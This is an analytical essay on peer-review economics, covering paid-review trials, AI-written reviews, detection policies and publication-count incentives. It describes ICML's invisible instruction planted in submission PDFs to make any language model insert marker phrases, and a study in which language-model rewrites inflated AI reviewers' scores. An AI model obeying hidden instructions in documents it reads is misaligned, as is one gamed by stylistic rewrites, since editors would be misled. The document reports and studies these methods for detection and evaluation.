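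The shorter deadline sped up reviews considerably at no cost to the journal. Adding the cash payment reduced the median time by a further eight days. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, also cites this result. Publishing review times had a smaller effect, mostly on tenured professors, who responded less to cash. None of the treatments had much effect on the share of people who agreed to review.

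Cotton and colleagues then tested a larger payment at the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* (*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, 2025). From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between offering invited reviewers $250 and offering them nothing. *Biology Open* has made payment its normal practice. It pays £220 for a review, but only if the reviewer delivers it within four working days and the editors judge it good enough.

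| | *Journal of Public Economics* | *Critical Care Medicine* | *Biology Open*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | $250 | £220 for a good review on time |
| Which reviewers got the offer | Random | Those invited in alternate fortnights | A pool of contracted reviewers |
| Invitations accepted, unpaid and paid | Little or no difference | 48% and 53% | 23% and 67% |
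| Speed | 8 days faster | 12 and 11 days per review | 37.7 and 5.5 working days to first decision |
| Quality of reviews | Little or no difference | Same median score | Fewer low scores when paid |

At *Critical Care Medicine*, the small difference in how often people accepted invitations to review could easily be due to chance. The offer of payment had a clearer effect on the share of invitations that led to a finished review, which rose from 42 to 50 percent. This was partly because people who accepted were more likely to finish when paid (94 percent, compared with 88 percent when unpaid). Editors scored about 60 percent of the reviews, and the median was 75 out of 100 in both groups. On the scale in *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025), a score of 75 means that the comments helped the editor reach a decision.

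The journal paid for many reviews that it would have received anyway. It sent 414 invitations that offered payment and received 206 reviews, and would have received about 175 at the unpaid rate. It therefore spent $51,500 for about 31 extra reviews, or about $1,640 each. The true figure could be far higher or lower, because the trial was too small to measure the effect precisely. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

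*Biology Open*'s results look much better, but the journal changed many things besides pay. According to The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*, reviewers apply to join the pool, ideally with at least five years' experience after a PhD, and promise to answer invitations within one working day. The journal began with a pilot in the second half of 2024. Gorelick and Clark's *Fast & Fair peer review* (2025) reports that the pilot covered every manuscript handled by two of the ten academic editors. There were only 20 such manuscripts, and they received a first decision in 4.6 working days on average, according to the editorial *Biology Open 2024*.

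*Biology Open* extended its paid review scheme to most submissions in spring 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that 98 percent of paid reviewers who accepted an invitation finished the review, compared with 87 percent of unpaid ones. Among those invited, 13 percent of paid reviewers did not reply, compared with 39 percent of unpaid ones. Gorelick says the journal now has to invite three people for each review, down from nine.

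The comparison group was not random. According to Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, papers still went through unpaid review if nobody in the pool had the right expertise, or if a sister journal had already reviewed and rejected them. Unusual papers are harder to find reviewers for under any system, and people who have signed up to review quickly will accept more often than strangers emailed unexpectedly, whether or not they are paid. The difference between 23 and 67 percent therefore measures the effect of the whole arrangement, not of the £220 alone.

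Still, the arrangement produced fast, usable reviews for an ordinary biology journal, and reviewers probably accept its strict terms because they are paid. Editors grade every review, and a reviewer who does badly is not paid or invited again. Few journals could impose such a penalty on volunteers they struggle to find.

Cost is the main obstacle to copying *Biology Open*'s paid-review pilot. The pilot cost £50,000 to £60,000, of which £16,820 went to reviewers, according to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025). Much of the rest paid for contracts and software that the journal needs to set up only once. With two reviewers per paper and the journal's 59 percent acceptance rate, reviewer pay comes to about £750 per accepted paper. A journal that accepted 10 percent of the papers it reviewed would need £4,400 per accepted paper from subscriptions, APCs or submission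 fees.

None of these payments matches an academic salary. At six hours per review, $250 is about $42 an hour, below the $69 that Aczel and colleagues use for a US reviewer. Even so, paying $250 for each of the 21.8 million reviews in 2020 would have cost $5.5 billion.

### Whether pay would drive out goodwill

People who review out of duty may stop if a journal starts paying for reviews, especially if it pays little. Economists call this crowding out. Bergstrom and Gross cite a study of Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy, and they kept coming late after the fines ended. Bergstrom and Gross warn that paying for reviews might be just as hard to reverse.

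The trials show no sign of this so far. Chetty and colleagues tested for it directly and found that after the payments stopped, referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline. The paid referees also did not become slower at reviewing for other journals. At *Critical Care Medicine*, people offered money agreed to review at least as often as those who were not. A single journal is therefore unlikely to lose many reviewers by paying.

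They give less evidence about what would happen if most journals paid. A reviewer who gets a single unexpected payment may keep reviewing for other journals for free, but one who regularly earns £220 from some journals may start to resent unpaid requests from the rest. Small society journals, which can least afford to pay, would suffer most. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that such journals might keep their volunteers by encouraging a sense of shared responsibility.

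Journals that pay reviewers might also be taking them from their competitors. If someone reviews a paper for *Biology Open* instead of another journal, a larger share of the people *Biology Open* invites agree to review, but the total amount of reviewing stays the same. A trial at one journal cannot easily detect this. Chetty and colleagues made a partial check by measuring how quickly their referees reviewed for other journals, but they did not measure whether those referees turned down more of the other journals' requests. Pay relieves the shortage only if it brings in new reviewers or persuades existing ones to spend more hours reviewing.

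Critics have also worried that paying reviewers could lower the quality of reviews. When *Scientific Reports* planned a fast track with paid reviewers in 2015, about 150 of its academic editors signed a letter threatening to resign, Times Higher Education reported. One of them, Arne Traulsen, feared that reviewers would take on as many papers as possible. Holcombe, who later helped estimate the value of unpaid reviewing, objected to similar schemes in 2011 because reviewers might feel inclined to return a favour by being lenient. *Biology Open* accepted 59 percent of papers with paid reviewers and 61 percent of those without, so there was no obvious sign of leniency there.

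A market in paid reviewing is growing. LaLIST's *Rémunéré à l’examen par les pairs* (2026), a French notice of a *Nature* article, describes a preprint that found thousands of freelance job offers to assess scientific papers. Reviewers paid a flat sum per report earn more per hour by working faster, and they can now work very fast by having a language model write the report. A journal that pays per review therefore needs to grade the reviews it receives, as *Biology Open* does, and the grading takes time.

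## Reviews written or assisted by AI

An unpaid reviewer, like a freelancer paid by the piece, can save time by letting a language model write the report. The editor sees whether the report arrives on time and looks sensible, but not whether the reviewer read the paper carefully. A poor report does little harm to the reviewer's reputation because the paper's authors usually don't know who wrote it. Conference reviewers also get several papers at once. ICLR (2026) received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about 4.2 each. If each review takes two hours, a model could save the average reviewer a full working day.

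Editors short of reviewers have reasons to accept reports they suspect were written by AI. Keeping a suspicious report creates no immediate work, while rejecting it means finding another reviewer, which can take several more invitations and weeks of waiting. AI detectors can also be wrong, and an accusation may drive away a reviewer the journal needs.

### Hakobyan's model

Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models peer review as AI reports become more convincing. The editor first announces how many reviewers each paper will get, what share of papers the journal will accept, and how much effort will go into detecting AI reports. Reviewers can decline, accept and read the paper, or accept and send an AI report. Authors choose how much to polish their papers, which makes them look better without improving the research. The editor sees only the reports and accepts the papers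 whose reports are best on average. In the model, a careful report reflects both quality and polish, while an AI report is random noise.

A reviewer compares three payoffs:

- decline: *0*
- read the paper: *R + ψ − c*
- send an AI report: *R + ψγ*

*R* is negative and represents the nuisance of taking on a review. *ψ* is the credit for a convincing report, and *c* is the effort of reading, which is lower for conscientious people. *γ* measures how convincing an AI report looks, from 0 to 1. Sending an AI report becomes better than declining once *γ* reaches *−R/ψ*. In Hakobyan's main example, *R* is −0.08 and *ψ* is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.32.

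Below the tipping point, only conscientious people accept, and all of them read the paper. In the example, they are one potential reviewer in eight, so an editor who invites 16 people gets two careful reports and 14 refusals. Just above the tipping point, the editor gets 16 reports, but only the same two people read the paper, and the editor can't tell which reports are theirs. As AI reports become more convincing, some of the careful reviewers stop reading the paper too.

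Authors gain when most reviewers stop reading papers, because they then spend less effort on polish, which only works on reviewers who read. That effort is wasted when every author polishes, since nobody's chances improve. The editor loses because the reports contain less information.

Hakobyan then finds that, before the tipping point, an editor who accepts fewer papers raises the quality of those accepted without leaving authors worse off. Fewer authors are near the cut-off, so polish is less likely to decide the outcome. Authors therefore spend less on polishing, and this saving outweighs what they lose from fewer acceptances.

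After the tipping point, authors polish little, so a stricter journal only reduces their acceptances. The editor does better to look for AI reports. If software catches and discards half of them, the share of careful reports rises from 12.5 to 22 percent. But when more reports are careful, authors go back to polishing, and the editor has to accept more papers to compensate them. That is the "right to monitor" in the title, and accepting more papers reverses the earlier advice to be stricter.

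The reversal depends heavily on the rule that authors must not be made worse off. In the model, accepting fewer papers always raises the average quality of those accepted, so an editor who could ignore authors would be strict both before and after. Hakobyan defends the rule by arguing that unhappy authors would resist the reform or submit elsewhere, which is plausible for an ordinary journal with many competitors but less so for Nature or NeurIPS. Reviewers in the model also don't expect to be caught, so detection lets the journal discard bad reports but doesn't deter anyone from writing them. The model also gives the journal no income, whereas a journal funded by APCs would earn more by accepting more papers, whether or not it did any monitoring.

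No combination of these policies restores the journal's decisions to their pre-AI quality. Hakobyan suggests that this would take something outside the model, such as paying reviewers or an enforceable ban on AI reports.

### How common AI reviews are, and how they differ

Gartenberg and colleagues scored 10,389 reviews by 2,519 people at *Organization Science* for AI writing, leaving out the reviews uploaded as PDFs, about a fifth of the total. More than 30 percent of recent reviews contain some AI writing. The fastest-growing group of reviews scores between 30 and 70 percent, which the editors interpret as substantial AI use in the writing.

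The editors compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. The reviews with the most AI-written text paid more attention to theory and less to data, by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. They were about as long as other reviews but much harder to read, and as a group they covered a narrower range of topics. The reduced attention to data is the most worrying difference, because weak evidence is the flaw readers most easily miss in fluent prose.

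AI use in the reviews had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably disregard these reviews and rely on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. The AI reviews may also have reached the same verdicts as human reviewers would have. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect, since going from entirely human to entirely AI-written reviews could plausibly lower the rejection rate by up to 9 percentage points or raise it by up to 15.

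The company behind the Pangram detector labelled 15,899 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated. Using these labels, Baumann and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews of different papers resembled one another slightly more than other reviews did, with an average similarity of 0.486 against 0.467 on a scale where 1 means identical. AI ratings also predicted acceptance less well than human ratings. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human rating 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI rating 71 percent of the time.

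Part of that gap may have causes other than review quality. These papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more ratings is more reliable. ICLR had also told the people making decisions which reviews looked AI-generated, so they may have given those reviews less weight.

### Rules and penalties

Under its stated policy, ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers ran two AI detectors on every review and, if both marked it as entirely AI-generated, emailed the area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers). The chairs were to treat this as one possible sign of a poor review. Reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews lose their place in the pool, whether or not they use AI. This approach avoids punishing someone who used a model to tidy up a sound review, but area chairs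 must judge each case.

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A prohibited it. Under Policy B, reviewers could use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their wording, but not to list strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could require Policy A for their own paper only if they were willing to review under it too. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to follow Policy A.

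To catch violations, the organisers put an instruction, invisible to human readers, in the PDF of every submission. It told any language model reading the file to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method identified 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A. Someone checked each case by hand, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

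ICML deleted the 795 reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected their 497 papers. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of each person's reviews had set off the trap. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference keeps the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other venues that ask.

The 1 percent is a minimum because the trap worked only on reviewers who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer, and news of the trap was public for most of the review period. The figure also can't be compared with the 21 percent at ICLR, which covers all reviews at a conference that allowed AI use.

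A penalty of this size can deter reviewers from cheating even if the chance of detection is low. Suppose a model saves a reviewer eight hours over four reviews, and losing a paper would waste 200 hours of work. If the chance of being caught is above 4 percent, a reviewer who cheats can expect to lose more time than they save. Enforcement also creates work for the conference, because area chairs had to find replacements for some of the deleted reviews.

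Most journals lack this leverage because their reviewers seldom have a paper under consideration there at the same time. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, one panellist described Wiley's rule that reviewers may use AI to polish their own thoughts but not to generate a report or read the manuscript. The *Annals of Statistics* relies on its general confidentiality rule, and the *Journal of Data Science* had no explicit policy. The panellists said that restrictions had not stopped reports that seemed to be AI-generated. *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls reviewers' private use of AI "shadow AI" and argues that journals would do better to run their own system, because they would at least know which model produced the assessment and who had seen the manuscript.

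### AI reviews that venues commission

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and could search the web for earlier work, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI, a conference sponsor, covered with free credits.

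Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' biggest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in finding technical errors. But respondents found them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain errors. About 54 percent called them useful and 20 percent did not. Among reviewers and more senior committee members, 49 percent said the AI review had missed something that a person would probably have caught, and only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

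The survey was voluntary, and authors were more positive about the AI reviews than reviewers were. Authors may also have judged the AI reviews more favourably because they gave no score or recommendation and were therefore less threatening. The pilot did not replace any human reviewers, so it saved them no time. AAAI needed more than 28,000 committee members that year, nearly three times as many as the year before.

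In 2025, ICLR used an AI tool to check reviews for vague or unprofessional remarks and email suggestions to the reviewers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, report that in a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews, 43 percent received suggestions. About a quarter of the reviewers who got them revised their reviews, which became clearer and more informative. Such feedback may well improve peer review, but it gives reviewers more to do.

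AI help with writing a review may save little time for careful reviewers, and the large savings go to those who don't check its output. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarise papers and phrase their points, but they took as long as before because they had to check its output.

Early screening also needs people. ICLR 2026 used software to look for references to papers that don't exist by comparing each submission's references with several databases. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An area chair and then the programme chairs checked what it flagged, and at least three people examined each paper before the conference rejected it. Software is still better suited to this task than to judging whether an idea is important, because it is fairly easy to verify that a reference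 is made up.

### How far to trust an AI reviewer

AI reviewers find many errors and miss many others. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter a great deal because an editor has to check every alleged error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems found about half of the errors planted in real papers.

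Litvak's result suggests that it is worth running several different systems. Baumann and colleagues are more worried about how much AI reviewers have in common. When they had AI systems review 60 of the ICLR papers, the reviews of each paper were more alike than those by ICLR's own reviewers. The systems also reused stock questions. Claude's reviews used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 22 percent of papers, whereas the most common phrases in ICLR's reviews appeared for fewer than 1 percent.

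The AI systems' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The NeurIPS experiments that Arbuzov and colleagues use imply a correlation of about 0.29 between two human reviewers. If the AI scores were similar because they tracked quality, they should also match human scores fairly well, so the models seem to have scoring tendencies in common that people don't share. This is a rough comparison across two conferences, and 60 papers are too few to estimate the 0.15 precisely.

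Authors can exploit those shared preferences. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the text of each paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. No person checked the rewrites or ran new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, rewriting raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about $0.25 per paper. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as using "robust" and "consistent" more often. The same rewrite worked on several models, whereas one that wins over a human reviewer may not impress the next.

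This also undercuts part of Hakobyan's model, in which polish has no effect on an AI report. If polish does have an effect, authors will keep polishing their papers for the AI after human reviewers stop reading them, and will not get the savings that Hakobyan's model predicts.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that current AI systems should not produce reviews, but accept AI help with tasks whose results people can easily verify. Their evidence is strongest against letting AI scores decide which papers are accepted. It applies less to a system like AAAI's, which gives no score and leaves people to judge whether its criticisms are right.

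Sharing an AI assessment with human reviewers can still make them think alike. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, uses an economic model to show that giving the assessment to only one of two reviewers can be better than giving it to both or neither. In an invented example, the editor has an AI assessment that misses five flaws in a paper. A reviewer working without it finds 40 percent of those flaws. A reviewer who has it wastes no time on problems the AI has already found, and finds 60 percent. The expected number of extra flaws found is then:

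| Who gets the AI assessment | Extra flaws found |
|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 3.2 |
| One reviewer | 3.8 |
| Both, and they follow the same leads | 3.0 |
| Both, and they search independently | 4.2 |

The best policy therefore depends on how similarly two people search after reading the same assessment. Gans points out that a journal can study this without knowing how good its papers are, by randomly choosing who receives the assessment and comparing how much the reviewers disagree. NeurIPS is running a related experiment in 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, it randomly assigns volunteers to review with no AI, with free use of a model or with a structured AI tool, and area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing how each was produced.

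### A staged funnel

The ranking scheme that Arbuzov and colleagues propose, in which every submission supplies a reader, also gives AI two jobs. Before the ranking, software turns back papers that are badly written or contain basic errors of reasoning, without judging the idea. A model then drafts the summaries that readers will rank, in a fixed format, and the authors correct them. For 1,000 submissions, the numbers are:

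| Stage | Papers in | Papers out | Readers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI check | 1,000 | 800 | None |
| Ranking of summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 hours |
| Full reviews | 300 | 245 | 1,800 hours |

That comes to 3.4 hours per submission, compared with 6 now. Most of the saving comes from giving fewer papers a full review, since the figure would be 3.8 hours without the AI check. These totals leave out the time authors spend correcting each summary, which is about half an hour.

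Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the funnel using a model fitted to the two-committee experiments at NeurIPS:

| | Three reviews for every paper | Staged funnel | Staged funnel, rankings three times as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance for a paper that belongs in the top 3–10% | 74% | 95.5% | 85.8% |
| Accepted papers that a second run would accept again | 50.5% | 72.6% | 60.4% |

"Noise" here means how much readers' judgements of the same paper vary. The main simulation assumes that one reader's ranking of a summary and the AI check are each as reliable as a full review, but nobody has measured either. The last column shows that the funnel would do better even if the rankings were much less reliable. Errors in the AI check matter more. If the check were eight times as noisy as a full review, the funnel would accept 93.4 percent of the top 0.5 percent of papers, compared with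 98 percent now. To spot such mistakes, Arbuzov and colleagues would send a random 5 percent of the papers that fail the check to the next stage.

A more basic limitation is that a good paper in the model is one that readers tend to agree on, so the model cannot show whether they are right. It also leaves out cheating and low-effort papers, which are the main reason to want a screen. An author whose paper fails the AI check could pay a quarter for a rewrite and try again at the next conference. Half of all papers would stop at the ranking stage, where authors would receive a rough position and the report from the AI check, but not the written review from a person that they now get in return for submitting.

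### Who keeps the saving

When a reviewer secretly uses a model, only the reviewer benefits from the time saved, and the journal and the authors get a worse review. When a venue uses AI openly, who benefits depends on what the venue does with the reviewers it no longer needs.

Suppose the example journal from earlier, with its APC of $2,500, can find enough reviewers to give 1,000 papers a year two six-hour reviews each. It then replaces one review of each paper with an AI review costing $1. If it still sends out 1,000 papers, the reviewers and their universities gain 6,000 hours a year. The journal spends an extra $1,000 and has fewer reviewers to chase.

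If the journal has been turning papers away for lack of reviewers, it can send 2,000 out for review instead. Its reviewers then work the same 12,000 hours as before. The journal earns another $470,000 if it accepts 30 percent of the extra papers, or $52,000 if they are weaker and it accepts 8 percent, less about $2,000 for the AI reviews. An APC publisher therefore has good reason to automate reviewing and use the time saved to publish more. A subscription journal that earns nothing from extra papers is more likely to let its reviewers keep that time.

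Growth in submissions can use up the reviewing time saved, even if the venue does not seek that growth. In *Peer Review 2027*, Munger favours using language models for specific tasks such as checking that an analysis can be reproduced, but expects rising output to remain a problem even if reviewing becomes somewhat more efficient. By Arbuzov and colleagues' figures, the staged funnel would have cut reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 from 184,000 hours to 104,000. If submissions kept growing at last year's rate of 42 percent, reviewing would take 184,000 hours again in less than two years.

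## Grants, subsidies and careers tied to publication counts

Submissions keep growing partly because researchers expect to gain from publishing more. According to the fourth premise, employers and funders create much of that gain. They do so through four channels:

| Channel | Who gains from an extra paper | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and cash bonuses | The author | Many employers count only papers in listed journals |
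| Subsidies per paper | The university, which may pass some on to the author | Governments usually fix the total in advance |
| Grant decisions that weigh publication records | The applicant | Assessors may look at only a few papers |
| Grants that pay APCs | The author, who publishes at no personal cost | The funder's rules on what a grant may pay for |

A grant that pays an APC doesn't reward anyone for publishing, but it removes a price that might have put them off.

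Language models can make even a small bonus worth pursuing by reducing the time it takes to write a paper. Suppose a university pays $2,000 for a paper in a certain journal, and an author has a 10 percent chance of getting in. The attempt is worth $200 on average, so an author who values an hour at $20 will try only if the paper takes less than 10 hours. Nearly all papers used to take longer than that. If a language model brings the time below 10 hours, the same bonus can start to affect behaviour where it previously had no effect.

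Universities have practical reasons to count papers. According to Organization Science, a management scholar can struggle to judge a paper in accounting, and promotion cases pass from a department to a university-wide committee and then to senior managers, each further from the subject. People at every stage can understand a number. The count also used to be somewhat informative, because a paper in a top journal took years of work.

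### The business-school test

If these incentives drive AI-written submissions, those submissions should have risen most at the universities that most strongly reward publication counts. Universities rarely publish their reward schemes, so Gartenberg and colleagues inferred them from how business schools reacted to a ranking.

In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how many papers they published in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. That journal's editors compared each school's yearly output in the 24 journals before the ranking (1990–2004) and after it (2005–2020). They called a school a "responder" if its output changed by more than the median. They then paired 48 responders with 48 other schools that had published about as much before 2005, and counted each school's monthly submissions to *Organization Science* from 2021 onward.

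The regression has this form:

*a school's submissions in a month = the school's usual level + the level common to all schools that month + β × (1 for a responder after ChatGPT, otherwise 0) + error*

The first term removes lasting differences between schools, and the second removes anything that affected all schools at once. What remains, β, is how much more submissions rose at responders than at the others. If responders went from 0.5 to 0.8 submissions a month and the other schools from 0.5 to 0.7, β would be 0.1. The editors estimated it for all submissions and for each band of AI score:

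| AI score of the abstract | Extra submissions per responder per month | Same, without mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| 15–30% | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| 30–70% | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Over 70% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| All submissions | 0.101 | 0.067 |

As the fourth premise predicts, responders increased their AI-assisted submissions more than the matched schools did, while the two groups showed no real difference in human-written submissions.

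The effect is small, though, at about 58 extra submissions a year from all 48 responders. About eight of these scored over 70 percent, which is fewer than one a month, while the journal received about 12 papers a month in that band after ChatGPT's release. The true contribution of incentives could be much larger, because other schools with similar incentives are outside the sample.

Nearly 60 percent of the extra submissions fall in the 15–30 percent band. Editors invited authors in that band to revise their papers about as often as they invited authors who used little or no AI. The test is therefore better evidence that incentives lead to more papers written with some AI help than that they lead to more bad papers.

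The evidence on mostly AI-written papers is weak. The full-sample estimate of 0.014 could plausibly be due to chance, and the estimate excluding mainland China and Hong Kong is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judging by the number of observations, leaving out those two places removed only four schools. Those four account for about a third of the overall effect and half of the effect in the top band.

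Gartenberg and colleagues warn that their measure of incentives is "noisy" and call for more rigorous analysis. If they mislabelled schools at random, the two groups would look more alike than they are, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. Non-random error could make the estimate too large. For example, a school that published much more after 2005 may simply have been growing, and if it kept hiring after 2022, it would have submitted more papers anyway, many of them containing some AI writing whatever the school rewarded.

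The test also covers an unusual kind of count, papers in 24 selective journals. A business school that rewards these papers gives its staff a reason to keep submitting to those journals, even though they reject most submissions. If a university rewards any indexed paper, its staff have a reason to look for the indexed journal that is easiest to publish in, and *Organization Science*'s records cannot show whether they do.

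### Paying by the paper

Some governments have paid universities for each paper, and some universities have paid the authors. These schemes predate ChatGPT, so they show how people respond to these payments without AI making manuscripts easier to produce.

South Africa has subsidised universities for papers in approved journals for decades and adopted the current type of formula in the mid-2000s. *Payouts push professors towards predatory journals* (Hedding, 2019) put the subsidy at about 100,000 rand per paper, then roughly $7,000. When a paper has authors at several universities, the universities share the credit. Some universities pass part of the money on to the authors, usually as research funds.

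South African output more than doubled in the decade after the formula took effect, although universities also gained staff and doctoral students. Some of the growth was in very low-quality journals. Mouton and Valentine (2017), in *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals*, found 4,246 South African papers from 2005 to 2014 in 48 journals that they judged probably or possibly predatory, meaning the journals took authors' fees without reviewing papers properly.

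The government sets the total budget for the subsidy, so the amount per paper falls as the number of papers rises. Suppose it divides 2 billion rand among 20,000 papers, or 100,000 rand each. A university with 2,000 papers receives 200 million rand. If every university doubles its output, each receives the same amount for twice the work. But if the others double and this one doesn't, its share falls to about 105 million rand. No university can stop encouraging its staff to publish more without risking a loss of income, even though universities gain nothing collectively. Language models make the additional papers easier to produce, but journals and their reviewers still have to handle them.

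The subsidy is still in place. McKenna objects that it also sends public money to the large commercial publishers, whose journals are prominent on the approved lists. McKenna also blames counting papers for careless use of AI. As evidence of carelessness, McKenna cites a study by Topaz and co-authors, which found references to non-existent publications in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Universities counted papers throughout those years, so the tenfold rise is due more to the new tools than to any change in the incentive. Counting papers may still explain why authors didn't check their references.

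Australia abandoned a similar formula after a long debate about its effects. From the 1990s, part of each university's research funding depended on its number of publications, and each journal article earned around A$3,000 regardless of the journal. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia's share of the world's indexed papers had risen 25 percent in a decade. Meanwhile, citations to Australian work had fallen behind those of comparable countries and output had grown most in journals with little influence, a pattern Butler blamed on the formula.

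Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) reanalysed the case in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and concluded that Australia's citation impact had improved after the formula came in. Butler and several other researchers disputed this. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Universities took time to pass the incentive on to departments, papers take time to write and publish, and citations take years more, so the result depends heavily on which year counts as the start. The dispute is about quality, and both sides' arguments are compatible with the formula having changed output.

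The design of a formula may matter more than whether it counts papers. Norway's formula gave three times as many points for an article in a leading journal as for one in an ordinary journal. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, found that Norwegian output rose without the fall in impact that Butler reported for Australia. Since 2017 Australia has based its main research block grants on universities' outside research income and on how many research students complete their degrees.

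Chinese universities paid authors directly. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected the reward policies of 100 universities and found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. In 2016, the average payment was about $44,000 for a paper in Nature or Science, several times a typical academic's annual salary, and about $1,000 for one in PLOS ONE, a large journal that accepts any sound research.

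Cash rewards seem to increase submissions more than publications. In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) compared countries' submissions to the journal Science with their incentive policies. When countries introduced cash bonuses for individuals, their submissions to Science rose, but the number of papers accepted did not. Science's editors and reviewers had to handle the extra manuscripts, while the countries paid bonuses only for accepted papers.

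In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop these payments and told assessors to look at a few representative papers instead of publication totals. The rules left universities to change their own promotion criteria, so a university that no longer pays cash can still promote people for publishing in listed journals. Four schools in mainland China and Hong Kong contributed heavily to the result of the business-school test, which faintly suggests that such pressure has continued. However, the test does not show why they contributed so much, and the ministries' rules do not bind universities in Hong Kong.

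### Grants, papers and more grants

Grants and publications can also reinforce each other. A researcher can use part of a grant to pay article processing charges (APCs), and the resulting papers lengthen the publication record that supports the next grant application. A language model can speed up this cycle by helping to write both the papers and the applications.

Before language models, winning a grant increased a researcher's publications less than one might expect. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared researchers who narrowly won a standard NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Many of those who missed out probably continued their research with other funding.

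Grants seem to lead to more grants. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme for young researchers. Applicants just above the cut-off won more than twice as much money over the next eight years as those just below it, although assessors had given them nearly the same scores. This was partly because those who missed out applied less often afterwards. Past grants may therefore lead to new ones as much through confidence and the prestige of past awards as through the number of papers.

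*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* provides the best evidence that AI speeds up the loop. This study of US federal grants, cited earlier for its findings on published papers, also used confidential applications, including unsuccessful ones, from two large universities. AI use in applications rose sharply from 2023. The more AI writing an application contained, the more it resembled projects that the same agency had recently funded.

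At NIH, applications with more AI writing were also more likely to win funding, and the same study links AI-assisted NIH grants to extra papers. The loop would produce this pattern, but the study found neither link at the National Science Foundation (NSF). The study covered only two universities, and researchers who took up AI early may have been better at winning grants anyway.

### Limits on grant applications

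Funders are also short of reviewers. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships received 17,058 applications in 2025, up 65 percent from 10,360 the year before, with a similar budget. AI probably made the applications easier to write, but cuts to US science were also sending researchers to look for jobs in Europe. When the budget is fixed, extra applications lower everyone's chance of success without increasing the amount of research funded. The lower odds give each applicant a reason to apply more often.

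Since September 2025, NIH has limited each investigator to six applications a year, counting new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions. It introduced the limit after finding that some people were using AI to apply in bulk, including one who had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Under the same policy, NIH rejects applications that AI has "substantially developed" because it does not consider them the applicant's own ideas, and it can stop a grant if it discovers this after making the award.

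Only a little over 1 percent of applicants had been submitting more than six applications a year, so the six-application limit stops extreme cases and barely affects the average workload. A researcher who goes from two applications a year to six triples the work they create for reviewers without breaking the rule. The ban on AI-developed applications could affect more applicants, but NIH would have to establish how someone wrote a proposal. The success of AI-assisted NIH applications in the two-university study suggests that reviewers were not rejecting them, although most of that evidence predates the rule.

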